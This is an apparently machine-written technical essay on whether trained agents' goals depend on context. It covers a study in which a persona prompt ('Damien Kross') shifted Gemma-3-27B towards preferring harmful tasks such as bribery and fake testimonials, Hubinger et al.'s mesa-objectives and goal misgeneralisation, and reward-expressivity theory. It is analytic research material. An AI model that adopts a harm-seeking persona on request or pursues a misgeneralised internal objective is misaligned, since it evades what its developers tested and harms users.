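# Context-dependent and persona-conditioned goals in trained agents

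## What it means for a trained agent's goal to depend on context

A trained agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in a way it learned through training instead of from hand-written rules. The term covers both a program that steers a figure through a maze and a chat model that answers questions and writes code. Some of these agents pursue different things in different contexts. The context is everything the agent receives that may change what it pursues: the prompt, a character someone has asked it to play, the conversation so far, and features of the situation. Different ways of describing such an agent lead to different expectations about what it will do next.

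In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly showed Google's Gemma-3-27B two tasks from a pool of 6,000 and had it choose one to complete. With no further instructions, the model ranked harmful requests lowest, including questions about bribing employees to leak information and faking customer testimonials with deepfakes. The researchers then added a paragraph before the tasks that gave the model the persona of Damien Kross, a character who enjoys suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. Under that prompt, the model leaned towards harmful tasks, and its least favoured requests included naming three types of renewable energy. The two rankings had a weak negative correlation (−0.146), so the persona did not simply reverse the model's preferences, but it changed them while the weights stayed the same.

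We can't determine this model's goal from its choices alone, because they fit three explanations. The model may be following an instruction, in which case its goal was always to be helpful and playing Damien Kross is a way of helping. It may have two sets of preferences, and the prompt determines which one it acts on. Or it may be a mistake to describe the model as having goals, because it simply continues text in the manner of whatever came before.

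### States, rewards and policies

Most of the vocabulary for such questions comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical scores for its actions. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to another state, possibly partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each available action, in every state. A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A Markov reward function depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

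Most tasks run over many steps, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on each of three steps adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. In every state, an optimal policy takes only actions that lead to the highest expected return.

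Few agents are optimal, and a common way to model their mistakes is the Boltzmann policy. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe this policy as a form of noisy optimality. The agent may take any action, but it is more likely to take better ones. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. If one action is worth 1 and the only alternative is worth 0, the agent picks the better one 50% of the time at $\beta = 0$, 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 5$.

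Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would account for an agent's observed behaviour. It requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward, for instance that the agent is optimal or that it follows a Boltzmann policy. Even when the assumption is right, more than one reward function usually fits the behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that two different reward functions can have the same optimal policy, in which case observing that policy cannot distinguish them.

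The reward that IRL recovers can also differ from whatever is going on inside the agent. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that perfect IRL would recover the behavioural objective, and the one that a learned optimizer uses in its search the mesa-objective. Both can differ from the training reward. Knowing the training reward is therefore never enough to establish a trained network's goal, and the network may have no internal objective to find.

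### Language models and fitted utilities

A chat model goes through two broad stages of training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and so learns to continue the speech of many kinds of people and characters. Post-training then adjusts it, using example conversations and scores for its replies, until it answers as a helpful assistant. A persona is a character, with its own traits and preferences, that a language model can enact. The Assistant is the persona that a chat model enacts by default after post-training. Developers often set the model's role and rules in a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the user's first message. Gemma-3-27B has no separate place for a system prompt, so Gilg and colleagues put the Damien Kross paragraph at the top of the user's message.

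It is hard to run IRL on a chat model in any literal way, since nobody has a tidy list of its states. Researchers therefore tend to ask it to choose between pairs of options and fit numbers to the choices. These numbers are its fitted utilities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models say which of two they would prefer. They asked in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each option an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and chose the values that best matched the observed choices under the rule

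$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If both spreads are 1 and $x$ leads $y$ by 1, the model should pick $x$ about 76% of the time. Adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction, because only relative positions matter. Comparing a task's raw score between two separate fits is therefore meaningless, but one can check whether the two rankings agree.

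A good fit is informative because incoherent choices would not fit. If a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, no consistent ranking can describe its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that the chance of such a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. This is decent evidence of order in the answers to one kind of question, but it leaves open whether the same order would appear under another persona or govern anything besides answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives a reason for caution about extending the result beyond answers. Its 28 sets of fitted utilities all predicted held-out choices with more than 85% accuracy. The models then did tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if their work won. The paper compares outcomes that a model ranked high with ones it ranked low, and reports a gap between utility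 and behaviour. A fitted utility is best read as a summary of choices made in one format and one context, which does not settle whether the model has a corresponding goal.

### Five things that resemble a change of goal

An agent that behaves differently in two contexts may still have only one goal. At least five situations can make it appear to have two, and people who argue about a model's "real" goal sometimes have different situations in mind.

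When the context changes, the agent may pursue the same goal by different means. A delivery robot that usually takes the lift might use the ramp when the lift is out of order, but it still brings the parcel to the same desk. Its behaviour appears to change only if we describe it by route rather than by destination.

The agent may also have the same goal but different beliefs. A navigation program with an out-of-date map takes a longer route to avoid a bridge that has reopened. Because the bridge is open, the detour is easy to mistake for a preference for the longer route, but the program would take the bridge if its map were corrected.

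A goal given by instruction is a different case, because the end point itself changes. A translation model produces French when the user asks for French and German when the user asks for German. The model could also be described as having a constant higher-level goal, which is to do what the user asks. That description is informative only if we can use it to predict something that we couldn't predict from the list of instructions alone.

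A model can also have different preferences under different personas, as with Damien Kross and the Assistant. This is hard to separate cleanly from following instructions, because the Kross persona comes from a typed paragraph that names some things the character wants to do. But the paragraph mentions only a handful of activities, and the model had to rank thousands of tasks. It doesn't mention renewable energy, for example, so the model filled in the character's attitude to it.

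Finally, the agent may have no goal, only different habits for different contexts. A maze program might get through every maze in training by turning left at brick walls and right at wooden ones. If something then blocked its usual corridor, it would keep bumping into the obstruction, whereas an agent with the exit as its goal would look for another way round. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about plants, which they say carry out heuristics that evolution selected and are not trying to achieve anything.

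In simple machines, we can tell these cases apart by blocking the route, correcting the map, or changing the instruction. This is harder in language models because several of the cases can hold at once. Gemma's behaviour under the Kross prompt could be instruction-following at the level of the whole conversation, a shift in preferences at the level of individual choices, and a collection of habits at the level of the network's computations.

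### The courier and the two doors

A much simpler agent makes it easier to see what each description of such behaviour implies. A courier carries a parcel past two doors in turn and goes left or right at each. It always goes left at both doors when the parcel has a red label, and right at both when the label is blue.

An observer who can see the label finds the courier's behavior perfectly regular. An observer who can't see it records the courier going left twice on some trips and right twice on others, but never both left and right on the same trip.

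The courier's task is similar to, but simpler than, one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), where an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever of the four that is. In both tasks, the right action at a given place depends on something other than the place itself.

### Four candidate descriptions

There are four descriptions to weigh:

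- A single reward function: one fixed rule scores every step, and the courier acts so as to maximise its return. The rule may refer to the label if the label counts as part of the state, a move known as state augmentation.
- A goal as an input: the courier has a goal-conditioned policy, one that receives a goal along with the state and pursues whichever goal it receives, and the label supplies the goal.
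- A mixture of objectives: the courier has several reward functions, and a switch, which an observer may not see, selects the one that governs a given trip.
- Contextual heuristics: the courier has learned computations that steer it when certain inputs are present, such as "left on red", and these need not serve any overall goal. Shard theory, an account of how reinforcement shapes what agents value, calls computations of this kind shards.

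Reinforcement learning doesn't settle which description of an agent's goal is right. Much of the field works from the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. But in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) treat reward as one of several languages for goals, and they observe that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. This leaves room to choose between descriptions, and the choice matters when someone has to predict what an agent will do in a new setting.

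Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" describe its training behaviour equally well. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two descriptions predict different behaviour. Someone who had wrongly settled on "reach the door" would expect the agent to walk to the door, but it would go to a red object instead.

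The same sort of question applies to the courier. It might get a parcel with a green label or no label, or somebody might swap a red label for a blue one after the courier has passed the first door. An observer cannot tell from records of its ordinary trips what it would do in any of these cases, and so has to rely on one of the four descriptions, which may give different predictions.

For a chat model, the new context is a persona or situation that its developers never tested. Suppose they test the Assistant at length and find that it reliably avoids harmful tasks. If one stable goal produces that behaviour everywhere, and the developers have identified it correctly, they can learn a good deal from the tests about contexts they haven't tested. But if the network switches between separate sets of preferences depending on the context, even a thousand tests of the Assistant may have sampled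 only one set.

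## When a single reward function can describe such an agent

Whether one reward function can describe the courier depends on what we count as a goal and on what we let the reward depend on. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, leaves both open. It is a claim about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", and nobody can prove or refute it without defining that phrase mathematically. Some researchers treat a goal as a selection or ranking of policies, or ways of behaving. Others treat it as a ranking of histories, the sequences of observations and actions an agent might go through. Under either definition, a reward function can describe the courier only if the reward can depend on the label, in which case one is very easy to find.

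### Goals as verdicts on policies

In their 2021 paper on Markov reward, Abel and colleagues imagine two characters. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is a learning agent who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. They ask whether Alice can always write a Markov reward function that conveys her task, and they let her specify the task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set must earn the highest possible expected return from the starting state, and every other policy must earn less.
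- A partial ordering of policies. Alice might sort policies into excellent, passable and forbidden ones, and their expected returns must follow that order.
- A partial ordering of trajectories, which are runs of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice could ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that to reach a subgoal within twenty.

For each of the three, they find tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In their main example, which resembles XOR ("one or the other but not both"), there are two states and two actions, and Bob must take each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states, which Alice wanted to rule out.

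A Markov reward also cannot express the grid task, in which an agent must always move in the same direction. Suppose the agent may start in any square. If all four acceptable policies are optimal, then every direction is an optimal move in every square, so zigzagging is optimal too. A Markov reward can make a move good or bad in a given square, but it cannot make the move good only if the agent moves the same way everywhere else.

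### A proof for the courier

The courier is a small case of the same problem. Leave the label out of the state, so that the state records only which door the courier has reached. A reward function then consists of four numbers: $a_L$ and $a_R$ for going left and right at the first door, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ for going left and right at the second. The four possible trips have these returns:

$$G(LL) = a_L + \gamma b_L, \qquad G(RR) = a_R + \gamma b_R,$$

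$$G(LR) = a_L + \gamma b_R, \qquad G(RL) = a_R + \gamma b_L.$$

Adding them in pairs gives

$$G(LL) + G(RR) = G(LR) + G(RL).$$

The returns of left-left and right-right always add up to the same total as the returns of left-right and right-left, so left-left and right-right can't both have higher returns than the other two trips. For example, raising the score for left at the first door raises the returns of left-left and left-right by the same amount. If left-left and right-right tie for the highest return, all four trips must tie, and the reward then gives the courier no reason to avoid the two trips it never makes.

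Abel and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general test. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards in the table. Each reward is for taking a particular action in a particular state, and its weight is how often the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. Alice requires the acceptable policies to tie and to beat the unacceptable ones by at least some margin $\epsilon$. Since the weights don't depend on the reward, these requirements are linear equations and inequalities. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, finds the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest margin is above zero, these rewards express the task, and if it is zero, no reward function does.

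The program only has to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. We can improve any unacceptable policy one state at a time until we reach an optimal policy, and this route must pass through a neighbour before it reaches an acceptable policy. If the neighbours all do worse than the acceptable policies, so does every other unacceptable policy. For the courier, the neighbours are left-right and right-left, and the equation above forces $\epsilon$ to zero.

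Abel and colleagues ran the test on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no reward function that described them. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies disagreed about what to do in more of the states. Abel and colleagues caution that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose, but this one matches what we would expect from the courier example. An agent that behaves almost identically in every context may well have a reward function that leaves the context out, but this becomes less likely the more its behaviour varies with the context.

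A reward function can also work in one environment and fail in another. Abel and colleagues construct a task that can be expressed in each of two environments separately, but not in both with the same reward function. For example, Alice might want Bob to press button 1 in the first room and button 2 in the second. In one building, button 1 keeps Bob where he is and button 2 sends him to the other room, so he ends up staying in the first room if he does what Alice wants. Alice can get this behaviour by rewarding him for being in that room. In the other building, the buttons' effects are swapped, so the same presses keep him in the second room, and Alice has to reward him for being there instead.

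Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the room, though they suspect that similar cases exist when the reward also depends on the action. This case would not be one of them, because Alice could give +1 for the correct button in each room and −1 for the wrong one, and that reward would work in both buildings. However, it would only list the buttons Bob should press, without specifying any result he should press them to achieve. As we will see, a reward like this can be written for almost any agent.

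### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from what happens to the agent and not from its policy. A goal ranks finite histories, and also gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. The ranking makes no reference to any environment, which only determines which histories are possible. They prove that a Markov reward function with a suitable discount reproduces the ranking exactly when it satisfies five axioms:

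- Completeness: of any two gambles, one ranks above the other or they rank equally.
- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Independence: if we mix the same chance of some third outcome into two gambles, their order stays the same.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
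- Temporal γ-indifference: if we put the same step in front of two histories, the gap between them shrinks or stays the same, by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to found expected utility theory. They guarantee that every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and that the goal ranks gambles by their average utility. They put no constraint on how the utility of a long history relates to the utilities of its parts, so the fifth axiom is needed to break it into rewards. Write $t$ for a single step, meaning one observation and the action that follows it, and $t \cdot h$ for the history that begins with $t$ and continues with $h$. The axioms then give

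$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. If we set the utility of the empty history to zero and apply the equation repeatedly, the utility of any history becomes a discounted sum of rewards.

A year earlier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derived a similar equation from an axiom they call memorylessness. It says that an agent's comparison of two possible futures starting from the same state should not depend on how the agent got there. Their equation gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier, possibly greater than 1, on all later rewards. Bowling and colleagues show that their own fifth axiom amounts to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ may take any positive value.

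Memorylessness alone does not lead to a plain sum of rewards. An agent might prefer A to B as the first half of a journey and C to D as the second half, yet rank A followed by C below B followed by D, because A could carry a small multiplier that makes the second half count for little. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to rule this out and set every multiplier to 1.

### Why a persona prompt can break the fit

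The equation for $u(t \cdot h)$ limits how an opening step can affect an agent's preferences. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step in front of both. The reward $r(t)$ appears in both utilities and cancels when we subtract one from the other:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Since $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, the opening step can narrow or close the gap between A and B, but it can't reverse their order.

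This gives a second proof that the courier has no reward function without the label. At the second door, left should rank above right after a left turn at the first door, and below right after a right turn. The utility of left at the second door would then have to be both higher and lower than that of right, which is impossible.

A persona prompt can do the same thing on a larger scale. Suppose a model normally prefers naming types of renewable energy (A) to writing fake testimonials (B), with $u(A) = 3$ and $u(B) = 1$, and a paragraph that makes it play Damien Kross reverses this preference by the same margin. The equation would then need $\gamma(t) = -1$, which the axioms do not allow. Allowing negative values would not fix this, because a single negative factor would reverse the model's entire ranking, and the Kross prompt did not do that to Gemma's.

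The argument relies on A and B being the same histories with and without the prompt. They are the same if the prompt appears once and later observations don't include it. If the prompt remains visible throughout, every later step includes it, so the reward function can score that step differently from one without the prompt. If a clerk shows the courier a coloured card at the depot and then puts it away, the doors look the same on every trip and no Markov reward fits. If the colour is on the parcel, going left with a red parcel and going left with a blue one are separate entries in the reward table, and the conflict disappears. A chat model is like the courier with the coloured parcel, because it reads the prompt again each time it produces more text.

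Completeness requires a ranking of histories with different prompts, so including the prompt in each history isn't enough to satisfy it. The ranking must compare a conversation in which Kross gets to do harm with one in which the Assistant gets to help. A model never makes this choice, because someone else writes the prompt. We could multiply all the rewards under the Kross prompt by a hundred and still predict exactly the same behaviour.

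In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object to completeness on more general grounds, arguing that some values may not be comparable. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's point that a stick can only be greater than a billiard ball in some respect, such as mass or length. Preferences that exist only relative to a persona may likewise be incomparable across personas. Anyone who describes them with a single reward function has to choose how to weigh one persona's preferences against another's, using a weighting that the model itself may not have.

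### Why a reward function is so easy to find with the context included

Once the state includes everything that affects the agent's choices, finding a reward function takes one line. Take any deterministic memoryless policy $\pi$, which is a rule that assigns exactly one action to each state, and define

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ receives the maximum reward of +1 at every step, and it receives −1 at any step where it departs from $\pi$. The policy is therefore optimal in any environment with those states and actions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that this makes the reward hypothesis true if a goal is just a desired policy of this kind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the question of which tasks a reward can express "rather trivial" under that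 definition.

When the state includes the label, there are four states (two doors, each with a red or a blue parcel) and the reward table has eight entries. Left-left earns $1 + \gamma$ with a red parcel, and right-right earns the same with a blue one. The earlier proof no longer applies, because it relied on both colours sharing one set of rewards.

Language models suit this construction unusually well. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. We can treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. While the weights stay fixed, the probabilities depend only on that text, so the policy is memoryless by design. The state includes the system prompt, the persona and the whole conversation. If the model always produces its most likely token, the construction above gives a reward function for which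 the model is optimal.

Chat models usually choose among likely tokens at random, but a similar construction works for them if we describe them as Boltzmann agents. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the model gives to token $a$ after text $s$. Choose action values that match these probabilities, and then work backwards to a reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

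Here $s'$ is the text when the model next acts, and the expectation averages over what a user might add in between. With this reward, $Q$ is the $Q^*$ of the Boltzmann rule, so a Boltzmann agent picks each token with the same probability as the model does.

So a single reward function describes Gemma as the Assistant, as Damien Kross and under every other prompt. There is also one for a model with random weights that produces gibberish. The text of a conversation only grows, so no state occurs twice within it, and two conversations with different opening paragraphs never share a state. The reward function can therefore fit the model's behavior in one context regardless of what the model does in another.

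The table would also be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{469}$ possible texts of just 100 tokens. We can fill in an entry only by finding out what the model does there, so the table can't help us predict its response to a prompt that nobody has tried. The existence of a single reward function is therefore no evidence that a model has a single goal. An argument for describing the model that way needs other support, such as how short the description is or how well it predicts the model's behavior.

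Bowling and colleagues have a more basic objection to defining goals by behaviour. They start from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If a goal is just a policy, an agent achieves it by carrying out the policy and has hardly anything left to compute. Defining goals by behaviour also allows odd goals. In one example from the 2021 paper, Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state that Bob never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so a goal that ranks histories could not distinguish them.

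The complaint is a good objection to the +1 and −1 reward, which just restates the policy. A courier maximising that reward would not have to work anything out, even if its usual corridor were blocked.

### Adding only part of the context

Many options lie between a reward that ignores the context and one that depends on all of it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective, including multi-objective reinforcement learning and a logic for describing events over time, and orders them as far as possible by what they can express.

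The most permissive repair is to let the reward depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are then enough. They set the reward for step $t$ after history $h$ to the change in utility that the step brings about:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

When we add up these rewards over a history, every term cancels except the utility of the complete history, which is what the agent was supposed to maximise. But computing the reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent may not have. Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to try to learn history-based rewards, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

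Often a much smaller memory is enough. Skalse and Abate mention the reward machines of Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues, which attach a simple automaton to the reward function. The automaton moves between a limited number of internal states as events occur, and the reward for each step depends on its current state. For the courier, the automaton only needs to store the first turn. The reward at the second door can then be 1 if the courier turns the same way again and 0 otherwise. Left-left and right-right now earn more than the other two trips, which was impossible with a reward that depended only on the door.

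This reward for matching turns leaves out the label, so it can't predict which way the courier will go first. It also differs from a reward for following the label in a case that the ordinary records don't include. Suppose someone pushes a courier carrying a blue parcel to the left at the first door. A courier rewarded for matching turns should then go left at the second door, while one rewarded for following the label should go right. We therefore have to choose which part of the context to add to the state.

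The same choice arises for a language model. A reward function that depended only on the current task and a single stored value, "Assistant" or "Kross", would be far smaller than one that depended on the entire text. It would be wrong if the model's preferences also varied with other details of the prompt. If it predicted the model's choices across thousands of tasks, we would have learned something about the model that we could not learn from the larger function.

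Another approach keeps the reward Markov but gives it several components. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a minimum for each component and counts a policy as acceptable if its expected return reaches all of them. Two components are enough for the courier. Give (1, −1) for left at the first door, (−1, 1) for left at the second, and (0, 0) for right at either, and require a return of at least −0.5 in both components. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the trips come out as follows:

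| Trip | First component | Second component | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-left | 0.1 | −0.1 | Yes |
| Right-right | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Left-right | 1 | −1 | No |
| Right-left | −0.9 | 0.9 | No |

Miura proves that a reward of this kind exists for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy visits the same states and takes the same actions there, on average, as an unacceptable one. The reward never needs more components than there are unacceptable policies.

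The result does not extend to policies that involve chance. A courier that tosses a coin at each door has expected returns of 0.05 and −0.05, so it counts as acceptable, even though it turns different ways at the two doors on half its trips. Adding more components wouldn't help, because on average the coin-tosser makes each turn as often as a courier that alternates between left-left and right-right, so it meets any minimums that both of those trips meet. Miura's approach also drops the idea that the agent maximises something, because it doesn't rank acceptable policies against each other.

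### Goals that no weighted sum of rewards can rank

So far, a reward function has only had to identify which policies are optimal or acceptable. Skalse and Abate set a higher standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds an optimal policy. They require the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the goal does, including the mediocre ones that training might produce. Scalar Markov rewards can't meet this standard for most goals in three broad classes.

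In the first class, the agent has several reward functions and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can reproduce the resulting ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Avoiding harm as far as possible and considering helpfulness only to break ties is not such a rule. However heavily we weight harm in a sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for a small enough increase in harm, and the rule forbids every such trade. Maximising whichever objective is doing worst is not a weighted sum either. Under that rule, the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward cannot depend on those amounts.

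A weighted sum of an agent's different sets of preferences describes an agent that makes the same compromise in every context. Suppose we give the courier +1 for each left turn and −1 for each right turn when the parcel is red, and the opposite when it is blue. The average of these two reward functions is zero everywhere, so it describes a courier that has no preference about where it goes.

The second class is goals that depend on an attitude to risk. An agent might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by making each further gain count for less. Skalse and Abate show that we can't build such an adjustment into a Markov reward when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and a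 constant, neither of which affects the choice between a gamble and a sure thing. Bowling and colleagues discuss a related case, an agent penalized for variable returns. They trace the problem to their fifth axiom and point out that adding to the state can fix it.

The theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, including ones that the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate note that the limit can disappear if we consider only possible trajectories, as in an environment that branches like a tree and gives no reward after the agent reaches the end of a branch. A conversation with a language model branches similarly, because each new token leads to a text that has not occurred before, so this limit too can disappear when the state is the full context. But writing the adjusted reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour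 in a different environment.

The third class, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, is about what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state, which the agent can follow without ever going back. For any particular environment, some ordinary reward function ranks policies the same way a modal goal does. But no single reward function does this in every environment, unless the goal's dependence on what is possible makes no real difference.

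We could give a courier this goal by penalising it for entering any corridor with no way back to the depot. To write the reward, we would have to go through the building and list those corridors. If someone later locked a door, the list would be out of date. A courier with the modal goal would start to avoid the corridors behind that door, and an observer who relied on the old list would conclude that its goal had changed.

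## Treating the goal as an input to the agent

We can describe the courier more simply by treating its label as a command. Its goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. Each goal has its own reward function, $r_g(s,a)$, so the courier has one for going left and another for going right.

In the usual set-up, which *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes, each run of the task begins with a random draw of a starting state and a goal. The goal then stays the same until the run ends. The agent receives it at every step along with the state, and $r_g$ scores what the agent does. Training looks for one policy that does well on average across goals:

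$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_g(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

### How one network learns many goals

The idea goes back to the 1990s. The 2020 survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* traces it from a 1993 paper by Leslie Kaelbling to Horde, a 2011 system that learned a separate value function for each goal. A value function gives the expected return from each state. Horde could update all its value functions from the same experience, but it had none for goals outside its fixed list.

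In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replace the collection with a single function $V(s,g)$ that takes the goal as an input. In the simplest case, a goal is a place in a maze, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering it and 0 for everything else. They lay out the values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then find a short list of numbers for each state and each goal, so that the dot product of a state's list and a goal's list approximates the corresponding value in the table. They train one network to produce the lists for states and another to produce the lists for goals. Since similar goals get similar lists, the networks can estimate values for a goal they were not trained on.

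Schaul and colleagues tested whether value estimates generalize to new goals by training on a random half of the possible goals in a small maze. The estimates were good enough to be useful on the other half. In a maze with four rooms, they trained only on goals in three of them, and the resulting policy could also reach goals in the fourth. The networks in these experiments learned from the true values, which an agent exploring by itself would not have.

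*Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that training on randomly drawn goals works only if rewards are frequent enough. An agent that learns from its own attempts will almost never get a reward early in training if the only reward is for reaching the goal. Hindsight methods solve this by changing the goal after the attempt to one the agent did reach. If a robot was supposed to reach the kitchen but ended up in the hall, its attempt becomes an example of how to reach the hall.

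Researchers now specify goals for such agents in text. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) trained agents on 256 written goals in Craftax, a survival game. They note that training a shared network on one task can change its behaviour on others. So the network doesn't store the 256 goals as separate items that we could edit one at a time.

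### Contexts that change more than the goal

A context can also change what the agent's actions do. The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, define a contextual version, in which each context $c$ selects a whole process:

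$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, p_c, r_c, \mu_c).$$

The states $S$ and actions $A$ are the same in every context, but the transition probabilities $p_c$, the reward function $r_c$ and the distribution of starting states $\mu_c$ may differ. One example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location and device, none of which changes during a visit.

We could instead include the context in the state, as in the construction that made it easy to find a single reward function. Hallak and colleagues advise against this when the context is constant. The enlarged process would split into disconnected parts, since a visitor's age doesn't change during a visit. They argue that this makes the model larger and worse at generalising. The enlarged state space doesn't indicate that the parts for red and blue labels describe the same corridors.

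Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, use this structure to infer rewards from behaviour. An expert demonstrates what to do in various contexts, and the method looks for a rule that turns a context into a reward function. In the version they analyse mathematically, the context is a list of weights that add up to 1, each state has a list of features $\phi(s)$, and a matrix $W$ connects them:

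$$R_c(s) = c^{\top} W \phi(s).$$

For the courier, let the two features record whether it has just turned left or right. A red label is the context (1, 0) and a blue label is (0, 1). Let $W$ give 1 for left under red and for right under blue, and 0 otherwise. The rule also predicts what the courier should do under labels no one has tried, which a table with separate entries for red and blue cannot do. A purple label that is 70% red is the context (0.7, 0.3), so a left turn earns a reward of 0.7 and a right turn 0.3, and the courier should go left. With an even mixture, it should be indifferent between the two turns.

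To find $W$, the method computes how far the expert would fall short of the best policy if the proposed rewards were correct, and averages this shortfall over contexts. If the average is zero, the expert's behaviour is optimal in every context under those rewards, but the rewards could still be wrong. For example, if every entry of $W$ is zero, all policies are equally good and the shortfall is zero, so the method has to rule out such solutions in some other way.

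Belogolovsky and colleagues also applied the method to records of doctors treating sepsis, where a patient's fixed characteristics, such as age and weight, supply the context. They report that the rule generalised to unseen contexts, while copying the experts' actions did less well. The main practical argument for making the context a separate input is that what the method learns from some patients carries over to others.

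Ignoring the context can make an observer infer the wrong reward even when the agent's preferences never change. In a small counterexample in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), the context affects only where actions lead. A simple form of IRL that averages over contexts assigns higher reward to states the expert visits more often, so it gets the order of two states wrong if the expert reaches the better one in half of its runs or fewer.

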